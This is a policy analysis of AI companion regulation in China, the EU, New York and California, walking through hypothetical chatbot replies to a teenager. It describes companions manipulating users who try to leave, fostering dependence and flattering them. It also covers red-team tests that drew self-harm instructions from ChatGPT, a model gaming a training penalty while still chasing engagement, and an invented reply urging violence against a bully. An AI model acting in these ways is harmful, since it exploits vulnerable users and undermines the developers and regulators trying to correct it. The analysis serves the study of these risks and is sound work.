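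### China's measures and what changed from the draft

China has the most detailed rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the final version on April 10, 2026, and it took effect on July 15, although its title calls the rules "interim". The rules have 32 articles, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

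They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in order to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. Several articles protect adults as well as children:

- A provider may not cater to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It may not manipulate them psychologically into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.
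- It may not make replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
- It must tell users that they are dealing with AI. If it finds that a user is showing signs of excessive dependence, it must remind her of this conspicuously, for example with a pop-up.
- When a user asks to leave, it must stop promptly and may not hold her back by continuing the conversation.

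China's rules also require services to remind every user about the time after each two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder among the measures for dependent users, but the article of the rules that requires it doesn't limit it to them.

Of the provisions in these laws, the rule on leaving comes closest to addressing the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and his co-authors recorded. "No, you're not going" would plainly break the rule, but it is less clear that "You're leaving already?" would if the app closes as soon as the user taps the button.

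The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft of December 27, 2025, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered any product that imitated human personality and interacted emotionally with people. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that this might mean companions alone or virtually all chatbots. The final text narrows the scope by adding the word "continuing" and exempting customer service, work assistants, education and similar services, as long as they don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

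The draft would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's consent. The stricter final measures forbid virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18, and require a guardian's consent before a child under 14 can use any other service of this kind. Providers must also identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and parental controls.

The final version weakens several protections for adults. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. The final version requires the provider to intervene with appropriate help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, but a human doesn't have to take over. The draft required providers to assess how dependent each user was, whereas the final version requires them to be able to warn of excessive dependence and to act when they discover it. Providers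 originally had to use the two-hour reminder to tell people to pause, and now they only have to use it to draw attention to the time. The final version also drops a ban on simulating an elderly user's relatives, and instead requires providers to guide older users and warn them of risks.

The final measures also dropped two smaller provisions from the draft. One prohibited false promises that seriously affect a user's behaviour, which might have covered "I'll always be here for you". The other required providers to give notice or make a public statement when they withdrew a feature. The final measures require notice only when a provider stops the service, so they probably wouldn't cover a change like Replika's in 2023, which removed a feature but left the service running.

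The final measures add fines, which the draft lacked. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, risks an order to stop the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (at most about $30,000). These fines are too small to matter to a large company, but an order to stop the service would matter. Providers must also submit a safety assessment to the authorities before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before listing it.

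The largest companies reacted before the rules took effect. Xinhua (2026) reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's main AI apps, had announced the suspension of their "AI agent" features. Maynard explains in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* that the Chinese word for "agent" here meant chatbots with a persona, many of them built by users, rather than software that carries out tasks. So a law meant to make companions safer led some providers to withdraw them. This protects people from becoming dependent on these characters in future, but anyone already attached to one lost it with at most a few weeks' warning.

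The measures have other drawbacks. The article that forbids inducing dependence also forbids content contrary to "socialist core values", so the same inspectors who protect users also police what their companions may discuss. Providers must collect emergency contacts and look for signs of distress in intimate conversations. The measures' central terms are also vague. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) argues that the measures need clearer definitions and that their test of who is vulnerable is too crude. It proposes adding a person's mental condition to that test.

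### The European Union

The EU has no law specifically about AI companions, so users have to rely on general ones. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban covers a technique only if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

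SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a French university law clinic that worked with the European consumer organization BEUC, thinks this ban will rarely apply to AI companions. The clinic objects that nobody can say with certainty which practices count as manipulative, and that the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. The second objection is slightly overstated, because the Act's preamble mentions serious effects on psychological health and harm that accumulates over time, which describes slow dependence fairly well. The difficulty is proving the cause, because an authority would have to connect a user's decline to a particular technique, and the user's loneliness may have other causes.

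A related ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The list does not include loneliness or grief, though a lawyer might argue that long isolation counts as a social situation.

The Act also requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Apps marketed as AI companions may fall under this exception. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the duty.

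The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, an older and broader consumer law, prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that distort a consumer's "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something or keep paying for it. It applies more easily to a companion that weeps when its user tries to cancel her subscription than to one that keeps her talking, if she pays the same monthly fee however long she talks. The DIGILAW report calls the directive's approach outdated for digital services. Enforcement also depends on separate authorities in each country.

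Data protection law has produced the best-known penalty. In 2025 the Italian authority fined Replika's owner, Luka, €5 million because it had no valid legal basis for processing users' data, an inadequate privacy policy and weak age checks. The fine did not concern whether Replika made people dependent. The law clinic tested three products and found that Replika had strong guardrails on content but still fostered dependency, while Character.AI allowed deception and sexualized content. Replika's result illustrates Fraser and colleagues' point that good content blocks are not enough to make a relationship healthy.

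The Digital Fairness Act might close part of this gap. The European Commission consulted the public about it in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the end of 2026. The law clinic wants it to ban exploitative personalization, features designed to be addictive, and AI that poses as a licensed professional. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text, so the Act will not bind any provider for some time.

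### Bills in the US Congress

On June 29, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety, by 267 votes to 117. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the act would require AI chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It omits the duty of care that many senators want for online platforms and has no clause overriding state AI laws. Its supporters say states could adopt stronger protections, but 44 attorneys general warned that the act might limit their power to enforce them.

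A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, aimed at addictive design and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Several senators had called the House package "toothless". The two chambers also disagree about age verification and whether federal law should replace some state rules. Neither package appears to have become law by December 2026, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Both packages are about children, so even a quick compromise would do little for adults.

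### What the rules would do for an adult

The table compares the laws already adopted. For the EU it covers only the AI Act.

| Law | Who is covered | Main requirements | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Operators of AI companions, perhaps not general-purpose chatbots | Suicide protocol; notice daily and every three hours | Attorney general | $15,000 a day |
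| California, SB 243 | Operators of chatbots that can meet social needs | Suicide protocol; notice if users would be misled; extra duties to known minors; annual reports from July 2027 | Injured users, in court | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
| Australia, online safety code | Services that can produce restricted material; model distributors | Risk assessment; age assurance or safeguards; complaints system; annual reports | eSafety Commissioner | A$49.9 million |
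| China, interim measures | Public services offering continuing emotional interaction | Notices; warnings about dependence; easy exit; crisis intervention; no virtual partners for minors; safety assessment | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | 200,000 yuan and an order to stop the service |
| EU, AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems in the EU | No harmful manipulation; notice unless obvious | Mainly national authorities | €35 million or 7% of turnover for manipulation |

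Suppose Nora spends an hour and a half with her AI companion in the evenings, and after six months she has stopped confiding in her sister. She never mentions suicide, and the companion never produces anything obscene.

In New York she would see a daily notice that she isn't talking to a human, which she already knows, but never the three-hour reminder. In California the operator might not have to notify her, because she isn't misled, and nothing she says would trigger the suicide protocol. Australia's code would hardly apply to her conversations. In the EU she could complain of manipulation, but an authority would have to prove a manipulative technique, a distorted decision and harm.

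Only China's measures describe her situation. They forbid providers from inducing dependence by catering to users excessively, and they require a provider to warn her once it discovers that she is too dependent. But the warning would tell her that the replies come from AI, and the evidence on reminders gives little reason to think that this would help. An order to change the companion's behavior would help her more, if an inspector could show that it catered to her excessively.

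One explanation for the gap is that lawmakers were responding to the deaths of teenagers. It is also much easier to write a rule about a threat of suicide, which can appear in a single message, than about a habit that takes six months to form. Xin, Shen and colleagues add in *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, that existing law and bargaining with industry kept American legislators from regulating emotional addiction or intervening on behalf of all users. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), a comparison based on China's draft, Xin argues that American law treats the form of relationships with AI companions as the user's own choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their social ties. The texts support this contrast, though the final Chinese measures moved somewhat towards the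 American position on adults.

There is a case for not regulating adults' use of AI companions. Nora may prefer her companion to her sister's company, and no law stops her from spending every evening on novels or television. Trials have found little average harm from moderate use, and a provider can't detect dependence without studying private conversations. Fraser and colleagues admit that "dependency" is a contested word here, since people don't usually apply it to comparable human bonds, but they still think the risk is serious enough to regulate and propose a general duty of care towards all users. By contrast, a New York State Senate bill would create an Article 48, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, which deals only with features considered unsafe for minors.

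Respect for Nora's choices is a good reason not to limit her evenings with a companion, but it hardly justifies letting the companion plead with her when she tries to leave. OpenAI's voluntary standards already treat emotional reliance in adults as a safety problem, which the American statutes do not, but OpenAI can rewrite those standards at any time. A legislature could prohibit companions from obstructing users who try to leave, as China's did in a two-sentence rule, without deciding how much companionship is too much.

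## Can the law say exactly what a companion must not do?

New York is the first American state to ban specific conduct by AI companions towards minors outright, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law adding Article 48 to the state's General Business Law. The article lists twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" that providers may not offer to users under 18, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

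The signed law appears to match the last printed version of the bill, S9051B. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the Senate's website lists that version as chapter 368 of the state's laws. The printed text gives January 1, 2027 as the start date, as does Levy's Associated Press report, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), but Bot Mutiny also found a news report that gave June 1. Some details may still change, because Bot Mutiny notes that the governor attached an approval memo, and New York governors sometimes use such memos to record changes that legislators have agreed to pass later.

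### The twelve prohibited features

Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a provider may not offer minors a chatbot with design features that, at any point in a conversation:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, whether as a real person or a fictional character
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
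- present personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asked for them
- flatter the user or engage in sycophancy
- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response
- use health information or personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session
- deceive minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature"
- simulate companionship or deceive minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation
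- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or illegal or abusive use of drugs or alcohol
- encourage secrecy about the conversations, isolation, or not seeking help from professionals or appropriate adults
- optimize engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails
- produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that urges a child to keep secrets from her parents. But about half of the list concerns things friendly people routinely say, and the exact wording of those items matters a great deal.

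Legislators changed that wording several times. The original version of January 2026, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), banned chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me", and banned flattery only if the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. The legislature sensibly dropped the ban on pronouns, but it also dropped the safety condition on flattery, so the final text covers flattery that endangers nobody. Press coverage can make the ban sound narrower than it is. *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action* (Gioino, 2026) describes it as covering flattering replies "built to keep kids engaged", but the text contains no such condition.

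### Three kind replies to a 16-year-old

Owen is 16 and lives in Buffalo. On Monday evening he tells a chatbot that he has a chemistry exam the next morning, and that he has been having panic attacks at school and has told nobody. The chatbot replies, "I'm proud of you."

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI, uses nearly the same sentence to show how hard it is to separate encouragement from prohibited flattery. A bigger problem than flattery may be that a chatbot claiming to be proud suggests it has a human emotion, and the text bans that suggestion without exception. The sentence may also imply a personal relationship, since people are mostly proud of those they have some tie to.

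A provider could train the chatbot to write "Telling someone was a brave thing to do" instead. This is arguably better, because it praises Owen without making a claim about the software. But the law doesn't define flattery, so a cautious company lawyer might delete the sentence even though it isn't insincere or excessive praise, which is what the word ordinarily means.

On Wednesday Owen opens the app again and the chatbot asks, "How did yesterday's exam go?" The question uses personal information he disclosed in an earlier session, more than twelve hours ago, so it very probably breaks the law. If the chatbot had asked how he felt about the exam, it would also have brought up his emotions unprompted. The law doesn't define a session either. If closing the app ends one, the chatbot may have to ignore the exam ten minutes after Owen mentions it.

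Owen would lose little without a friendly question about chemistry. The Future of Privacy Forum gives a more serious example, which Brinsa also reports. A child tells a chatbot about her peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may prevent the chatbot from using what she told it to warn her.

The same problem affects suicide prevention. Suppose Owen had written on Monday that he wanted to die, then asked an innocent-looking question about painkillers on Wednesday. OpenAI introduced its safety summaries to help ChatGPT connect messages like these, but Monday's message is information about his mental health, and by Wednesday it is too old to use. The text has no exception for safety. A provider could argue that a separate monitoring system, not a feature of the companion, made the connection, but it would risk a penalty if a court disagreed.

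The twelve-hour limit on memory has an uncertain benefit and could put the child with the allergy in real danger. The sponsors understandably wanted to limit memory, since remembering personal details makes software seem like a friend. But in the UK AI Security Institute's month-long trial with adults, memory mostly made no difference, though teenagers may react differently.

Later on Wednesday, Owen asks what to do about the panic attacks. The chatbot answers, "I think you should tell your mother." The words "I think" present this as a personal opinion, and "you should" may suggest authority. Article 48 prohibits a chatbot from steering Owen away from appropriate adults. Read literally, it also prohibits this answer, which is one of the most natural ways to encourage him to talk to one.

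The chatbot could write "Telling your mother could help" and stay within the law. If a change of grammar is enough to comply, the ban on opinions does little to protect anyone. A chatbot can present bad advice as an impersonal fact, and a teenager may be more inclined to believe it in that form.

Oddly, the law would also apply to a history tutor that speaks as Abraham Lincoln, because the tutor suggests that it is a real human being. The ban on deceiving minors about the chatbot's "non-sentient nature" treats an open question as closed. If a chatbot told Owen that nobody knows for certain whether systems like it feel anything, the answer would be accurate, but the attorney general could call it deceptive.

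An attorney general is very unlikely to sue over "I'm proud of you". But the list's main advantage is supposed to be certainty, and providers don't have that if they must rely on the good sense of whoever holds the office.

### A harmful reply that the list misses

On Thursday Owen writes that a boy in his class keeps humiliating him and that he wants to hurt the boy. The chatbot replies, "Bullies usually stop once somebody injures them. After school is the best time, when no teachers are around."

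This is by far the worst of the four replies, but the list doesn't seem to cover it. The chatbot doesn't claim to have feelings, offer a personal opinion, flatter Owen or mention any relationship with him. It doesn't mention self-harm, drugs or sex, and it doesn't tell him to hide the conversation or avoid help.

An earlier amended version of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) would have covered the reply, because it listed "substantial physical harm to others" alongside suicide and self-harm. The final version left those words out. The attorney general can't easily restore them by regulation, because the office can add only features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. Other laws may apply if Owen attacks the boy, but Article 48 was supposed to stop dangerous replies before anyone got hurt.

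*AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a California legislative analysis, describes a similar alleged case, from a lawsuit about a 17-year-old in Texas whose parents tried to limit his use of a chatbot. The chatbot reportedly told him that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children killing their parents, and that it had no hope for his parents. New York's law would probably prohibit that reply because it expresses an opinion, which is a strange reason to object to it.

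The list also only partly covers companions that try to stop users leaving. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside. The ban on emotional appeals covers this, so a companion can't tell Owen "Please don't leave, I need you!" But in the experiments by De Freitas and his co-authors, the promise of "one more thing" kept people talking longest, and a chatbot can make that promise without an emotional appeal. "There's one more thing about your exam" would probably be lawful if Owen had mentioned the exam a few minutes earlier.

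The ban on optimizing engagement may not cover this, because it applies only when engagement overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, and a provider that has no guardrail about goodbyes has nothing to override. On this reading, providers that have taken the fewest precautions have the fewest obligations under the clause.

### Which chatbots count as companions?

Any law about companions has to separate them from other software. New York and California have tried three ways of writing the exemption.

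| Law | Which chatbots are exempt | What the exemption depends on | Is ChatGPT covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 (2025) | Those "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance | The provider's plans and advertising | Perhaps not |
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Those used only for customer service, productivity and similar purposes | What people do with the chatbot | Probably |
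| New York, Article 48 (2026) | Those offered solely for customer service, or for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and unable to discuss anything else; also internal business tools | Mostly what the chatbot can do | Probably |

A provider can largely control whether its product meets the "primarily designed" test, because it writes the advertising. It could sell an affectionate companion as a productivity coach and defend that label later. The "used only for" wording closes that loophole but makes the provider's duties depend on how customers use the product. If a programmer starts confiding in a coding assistant, people no longer use it only for work, and its maker may not know.

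Article 48's test is easier to check, since an inspector can ask the chatbot an off-topic question and see whether it answers. But language models are hard to confine to one subject. An airline's booking assistant may lose its exemption if a customer talks it into writing a love poem, even though people wouldn't think of the assistant as a companion.

Apart from its exemptions, Article 48 covers every generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. The Business Council, a lobby group for New York employers, complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that this definition takes in homework tutors, reading aids, shopping assistants and coding tools. It also objected that the bill had no exemption for education, and that poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose most. Legislators later added the exemption for research and technical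 assistance. This might cover a tutor that can discuss only algebra, if a court counts algebra lessons as technical assistance, but it won't cover ChatGPT, even when a student uses it for homework.

Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill, defends the broad definition on the grounds that children often start with schoolwork and then move on to personal subjects. By then, it argues, they are more likely to take the chatbot's replies as advice from a trusted friend. The surveys also support a broad definition, since young people use ChatGPT as a companion more than they use the apps sold for that purpose.

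Covering many kinds of chatbot is defensible, but it makes such broad bans harder to justify. A rule against remembering personal details makes some sense for an AI boyfriend, but much less for a French tutor that needs a record of which verbs a student got wrong last week. The law would work better if it applied a few bans to every chatbot and the rest only to those that present themselves as a friend or partner.

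The two New York laws together also leave a gap. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the 2025 law (Article 47) uses unprompted emotional questions to define an AI companion, and the 2026 law (Article 48) treats them as unsafe for minors. A provider might obey Article 48 by building a separate version for teenagers that never asks such questions. It could then argue that this version isn't an AI companion under Article 47, and so doesn't need that law's protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide. The legislature can't have wanted this. Its provision that Article 48 doesn't amend Article 47 doesn't close the gap, because the gap comes from Article 47's own definition.

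### Knowing a user's age and having to find out

Article 48 defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. On its own, this definition would give providers a reason not to ask users their age, as California's SB 243 does. But the law also forbids a provider from offering the listed features to anyone unless it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a covered minor. The Business Council thinks these two standards contradict each other.

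They are awkward together, but they can be read consistently. A provider that has never checked Owen's age doesn't know that he is a minor, but it still breaks the law by offering him the features without checking. If it has checked, and Owen has fooled a reasonable system into classifying him as an adult, the provider has done what the law requires and still doesn't know his real age. So "actual knowledge" seems to protect a provider that makes an honest mistake, but not one that avoids finding out.

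This burdens adults. Until the attorney general issues rules, a provider may take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. A 45-year-old who wants a chatbot that remembers her divorce will therefore have to provide some evidence of her age. Providers must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't use government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. They must also delete the information immediately after the check, with narrow legal exceptions.

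Under the main prohibition, a provider that removed all twelve kinds of feature for everyone would seem to have no need to verify ages, although some reports state that every company must now do so. Few providers will choose this, because it would mean selling adults a chatbot that has no opinions and can't use what they told it yesterday. There is also no exception for parental consent, so a mother can't authorize a tutor that remembers her 17-year-old's dyslexia.

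### The case for a firm list, and the objections to it

Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill and developed it with Attorney General Letitia James. It passed unanimously in June, in a year when technology companies had "killed or gutted" similar bills elsewhere, according to Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against those companies. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, praises the bill's "clear feature-based guardrails" in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*.

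The best argument for listing what a companion must not do is that the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. If Owen's companion claims to be his girlfriend, the transcript is enough. Under the EU's ban on manipulation, the state would also have to prove that the companion distorted a decision and caused or was likely to cause harm, and that evidence could take years to gather. Fox Rothschild contrasts New York's outright bans with laws in other states that require "reasonable measures". In New York, a provider can't defend itself by showing that it had a good policy and a diligent safety team.

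The law covers features that produce the listed behaviour "at any point", and the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether one unexpected reply would be a violation. A provider might argue that a stray sentence is a fault and not a "design feature", but the law doesn't settle this.

The maximum penalty depends heavily on the answer. Suppose 100,000 teenagers in New York each receive 20 replies a day, and one reply in 10,000 contains something on the list. If each of those 200 daily replies is a violation, the maximum penalty grows by $5 million a day. If offering a feature counts as a single violation however many people encounter it, the maximum for all twelve categories is $300,000.

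The Business Council wanted companies to have a chance to fix a violation before facing a penalty. This seems fair for stray replies, since no developer can promise that a language model will never write a particular kind of sentence. The council also claimed that the ban on emotional questions would cover "How can I help you today?", which isn't about emotions. Its objection was stronger for an app for mental health check-ins, which needs to ask how a user is feeling. It also thought that companies shouldn't be liable for a chatbot that clearly discloses that it is an AI. But people become attached to companions they know to be artificial, so disclosure isn't much of a defence.

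The council also asked legislators to let Article 47 work first, since it was less than six months old. But the two laws address different problems. Article 47 deals with suicide protocols and notices, so several more years of it would reveal little about whether flattery harms teenagers.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, identified the central difficulty when she told Levy it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". According to Brinsa, the industry group Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, considers the law seriously flawed. It warns that providers may have to cut back homework help, and it also raises free speech concerns.

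The claim about homework is partly exaggerated. A chatbot can explain photosynthesis, or point out that an essay's second paragraph has no evidence, without breaking any item on the list. But it would have to avoid phrases like "I think" and "great question", which models have learned from human writing and from raters who like praise. A provider that doubts its model can do this may block teenagers, as three of China's largest AI apps did with their persona chatbots.

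### California's vetoed bill

A year earlier, California nearly adopted a different kind of law, AB 1064. It would have prohibited providers from making a companion chatbot available to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, providing therapy without professional supervision, and having erotic conversations. The bill would clearly have covered the chatbot in Owen's Thursday conversation.

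The bill also dealt with flattery more carefully than New York's law does. It prohibited only excessive sycophancy, which it defined as putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires above factual accuracy or the child's safety. Under that definition, a companion could say "I'm proud of you" but couldn't tell Owen that he doesn't need help with his panic attacks.

The weakness was in the words "foreseeably capable". A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any sentence. If a very safe chatbot encourages self-harm in one reply out of a million, and Californian children receive ten million replies a week, it will encourage self-harm about ten times a week. The provider can foresee this with near certainty, so a literal reading would bar it from offering the chatbot to any child.

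Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 for roughly this reason. In the veto message reproduced in *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, he called the conduct the bill targeted "abhorrent" but feared that its restrictions might lead to a total ban on minors' use. He added that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely.

A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association added that the right reply can depend on who is asking. Tips on losing weight can help one user and encourage an eating disorder in another, and the chatbot can't tell them apart unless the second one mentions her illness. Another of the coalition's examples was a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT about Santa Claus. Most parents would want the reply to take the child's beliefs into account.

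Courts may rarely read "foreseeable" so literally, and a judge might have asked whether the risk was serious and whether the provider could have reduced it. But no provider could have known that before the first lawsuits, and until then the safest course would have been to exclude everyone under 18. An amendment that set a maximum failure rate in a specified test would have met much of the governor's objection while still addressing the harms.

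Newsom promised to work on another bill, and in September 2026 he signed SB 1119. According to Brinsa, it generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, along with risk assessments and independent audits.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what people may do, from standards, which leave much of that to be decided afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. A driver who does 60 on an empty road breaks the rule without harming anyone, while one who does 54 in thick fog obeys it and may kill somebody. The standard handles both cases correctly, but drivers have to guess what a court will later consider reasonable.

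Owen's conversations with the chatbot show the same weaknesses in New York's list, which probably forbids a question about his exam and permits advice on when to attack a classmate. California's standard would have forbidden the advice and allowed the question, but it left providers unsure whether they could serve children at all. When the law is unclear, a careful company will remove more than it requires and a reckless one will risk breaking it, so the uncertainty can hurt the careful company more.

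Precise rules are also easier to evade, and with language models nobody has to plan the evasion. Suppose a developer penalizes a companion in training for writing "I miss you", but also rewards it for keeping users active. The training will favour wording that keeps users active without triggering the penalty, such as "It's been quiet here this week". The engineers may never notice, and a lonely teenager who receives that message will feel much the same as if it had said "I miss you".

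New York's law is less precise than it looks, because a court has to decide what counts as "flattery", "emotional appeals" or "matters personal to the user". These items work as standards even though they appear in a list of bans. Providers therefore have to guess what is banned, and reasonable efforts are no defense if they guess wrong. The twelve-hour limit is the most exact item on the list, but it interferes with an allergy warning.

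A legislature can combine the two approaches in one clause by stating the purpose and adding examples. It could prohibit praise that puts the user's approval above the truth or her safety, and state that encouraging a minor who has asked for help is lawful. Providers would have a few clear examples to train and test against, and a court could still deal with tricks nobody foresaw.

New York could fix some of these problems without a new law, because the attorney general can issue regulations to carry out Article 48. A regulation could explain what counts as flattery, define a session, and make clear that advice to talk to a parent isn't a personal opinion. It probably couldn't allow the allergy warning, because the statute expressly covers health information from earlier sessions. The legislature would have to add an exception for safety, and it could restore the five missing words about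 harm to others in the same bill.

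## Who can check that a companion obeys the rules, and make it obey?

A well-worded ban does little good if nobody can tell when a companion breaks it. The provider holds the records of what its companion has written, but a user sees only her own conversations, and a regulator sees none unless someone hands them over.

### Why companions are hard to inspect

*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a European Policy Centre paper, explains why a few spot checks can miss a great deal. A model may flatter a lonely user who wants approval and still give balanced answers to someone asking about facts. It may plead with users who try to leave, but only in some languages, and the EU has 24 official ones.

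Outsiders can do some checking with ordinary accounts. Goutbeek describes a test in which researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds. Within two minutes they got ChatGPT to explain how to self-harm, and after 65 minutes it had written a suicide plan. The test proved that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they fail for real children, most of whom aren't trying to get around them.

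Showing that a companion is safe takes far more work than showing that it isn't. If an inspector holds 300 test conversations and finds no violation, she can be 95% confident only that the companion breaks the rule in fewer than about 1% of such conversations. (The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests.) On a service with a million conversations a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 violations a day. She would need 30,000 clean tests to lower the limit to 100 violations a day, and the result would hold only for the kinds of user she had imitated.

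Dependence that takes months to develop is harder still to test for. An inspector can use software to simulate a user and generate six months of messages in an afternoon. This would show whether the companion becomes more possessive over time, but not whether a real person would lose touch with her family. A study of real people would take six months, and the companion may change during that time. At the rate OpenAI updated GPT-4o in its first year, such a study would have covered two or three versions, and a pass for the first would have been weak evidence about the last.

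The provider has much better evidence, because it has the logs, the test results and advance knowledge of every update. California's newest law is meant to make providers use that evidence and let an auditor check their work.

### California's SB 1119

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. It passed the two houses by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, keeps SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers ChatGPT. The law protects only users under 18. An operator that excludes minors has little to do beyond determining users' ages and publicly explaining how it does so.

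Most of the duties begin on July 1, 2027. From then on, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new companion or substantially changes an existing one. The assessment must summarize any tests for foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify doing so. The operator must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it has found.

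Children's accounts will start with four restrictions, which only a parent with a linked account can change:

- The companion doesn't use earlier conversations in later ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most an hour.
- Total use of the operator's companions is limited to two hours a day.

The first restriction has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, so a chatbot in California may remember a child's peanut allergy, which New York's law would probably make it ignore. The second restriction removes the easiest way for a companion to send a child an "I miss you" message.

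Operators must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of conduct. These include encouraging self-harm or serious harm to others, discouraging breaks, expressing romantic interest, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The list includes flattery only if it is excessive and out of proportion to the context. Unlike New York's list, it covers the advice about attacking a classmate. Because the law requires only reasonable measures, a single stray reply doesn't automatically break it.

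The duty to alert parents is weaker than the authors' press release suggests. If the operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, unless this risks serious harm to the child, or give the child a quick connection to a crisis line, or both. An operator can therefore comply without telling a parent. Once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with the chats, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This rule would have preserved the kind of messages Megan Garcia wanted to read after her son's death, but it wouldn't have given her a new right to see them, because the law doesn't expand parents' existing rights to request data.

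SB 1119's timetable also seems to contain a mistake. The bill deletes SB 243's special protections for known minors, and nothing in the text delays that change. California laws normally take effect on January 1, but the replacement protections don't start until July. Unless the legislature fixes this, for the first half of 2027 operators will apparently have no duty under either law to remind children to take breaks.

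A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A single negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost a company up to $500 million. Injured children can sue for their actual losses and legal fees, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

### What auditors will check and what the public will see

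Each operator must have an independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before its first public release if that is later, and every two years after that. An update requires an audit only if it is substantial and the operator's own risk assessment shows that it increases the risk to children.

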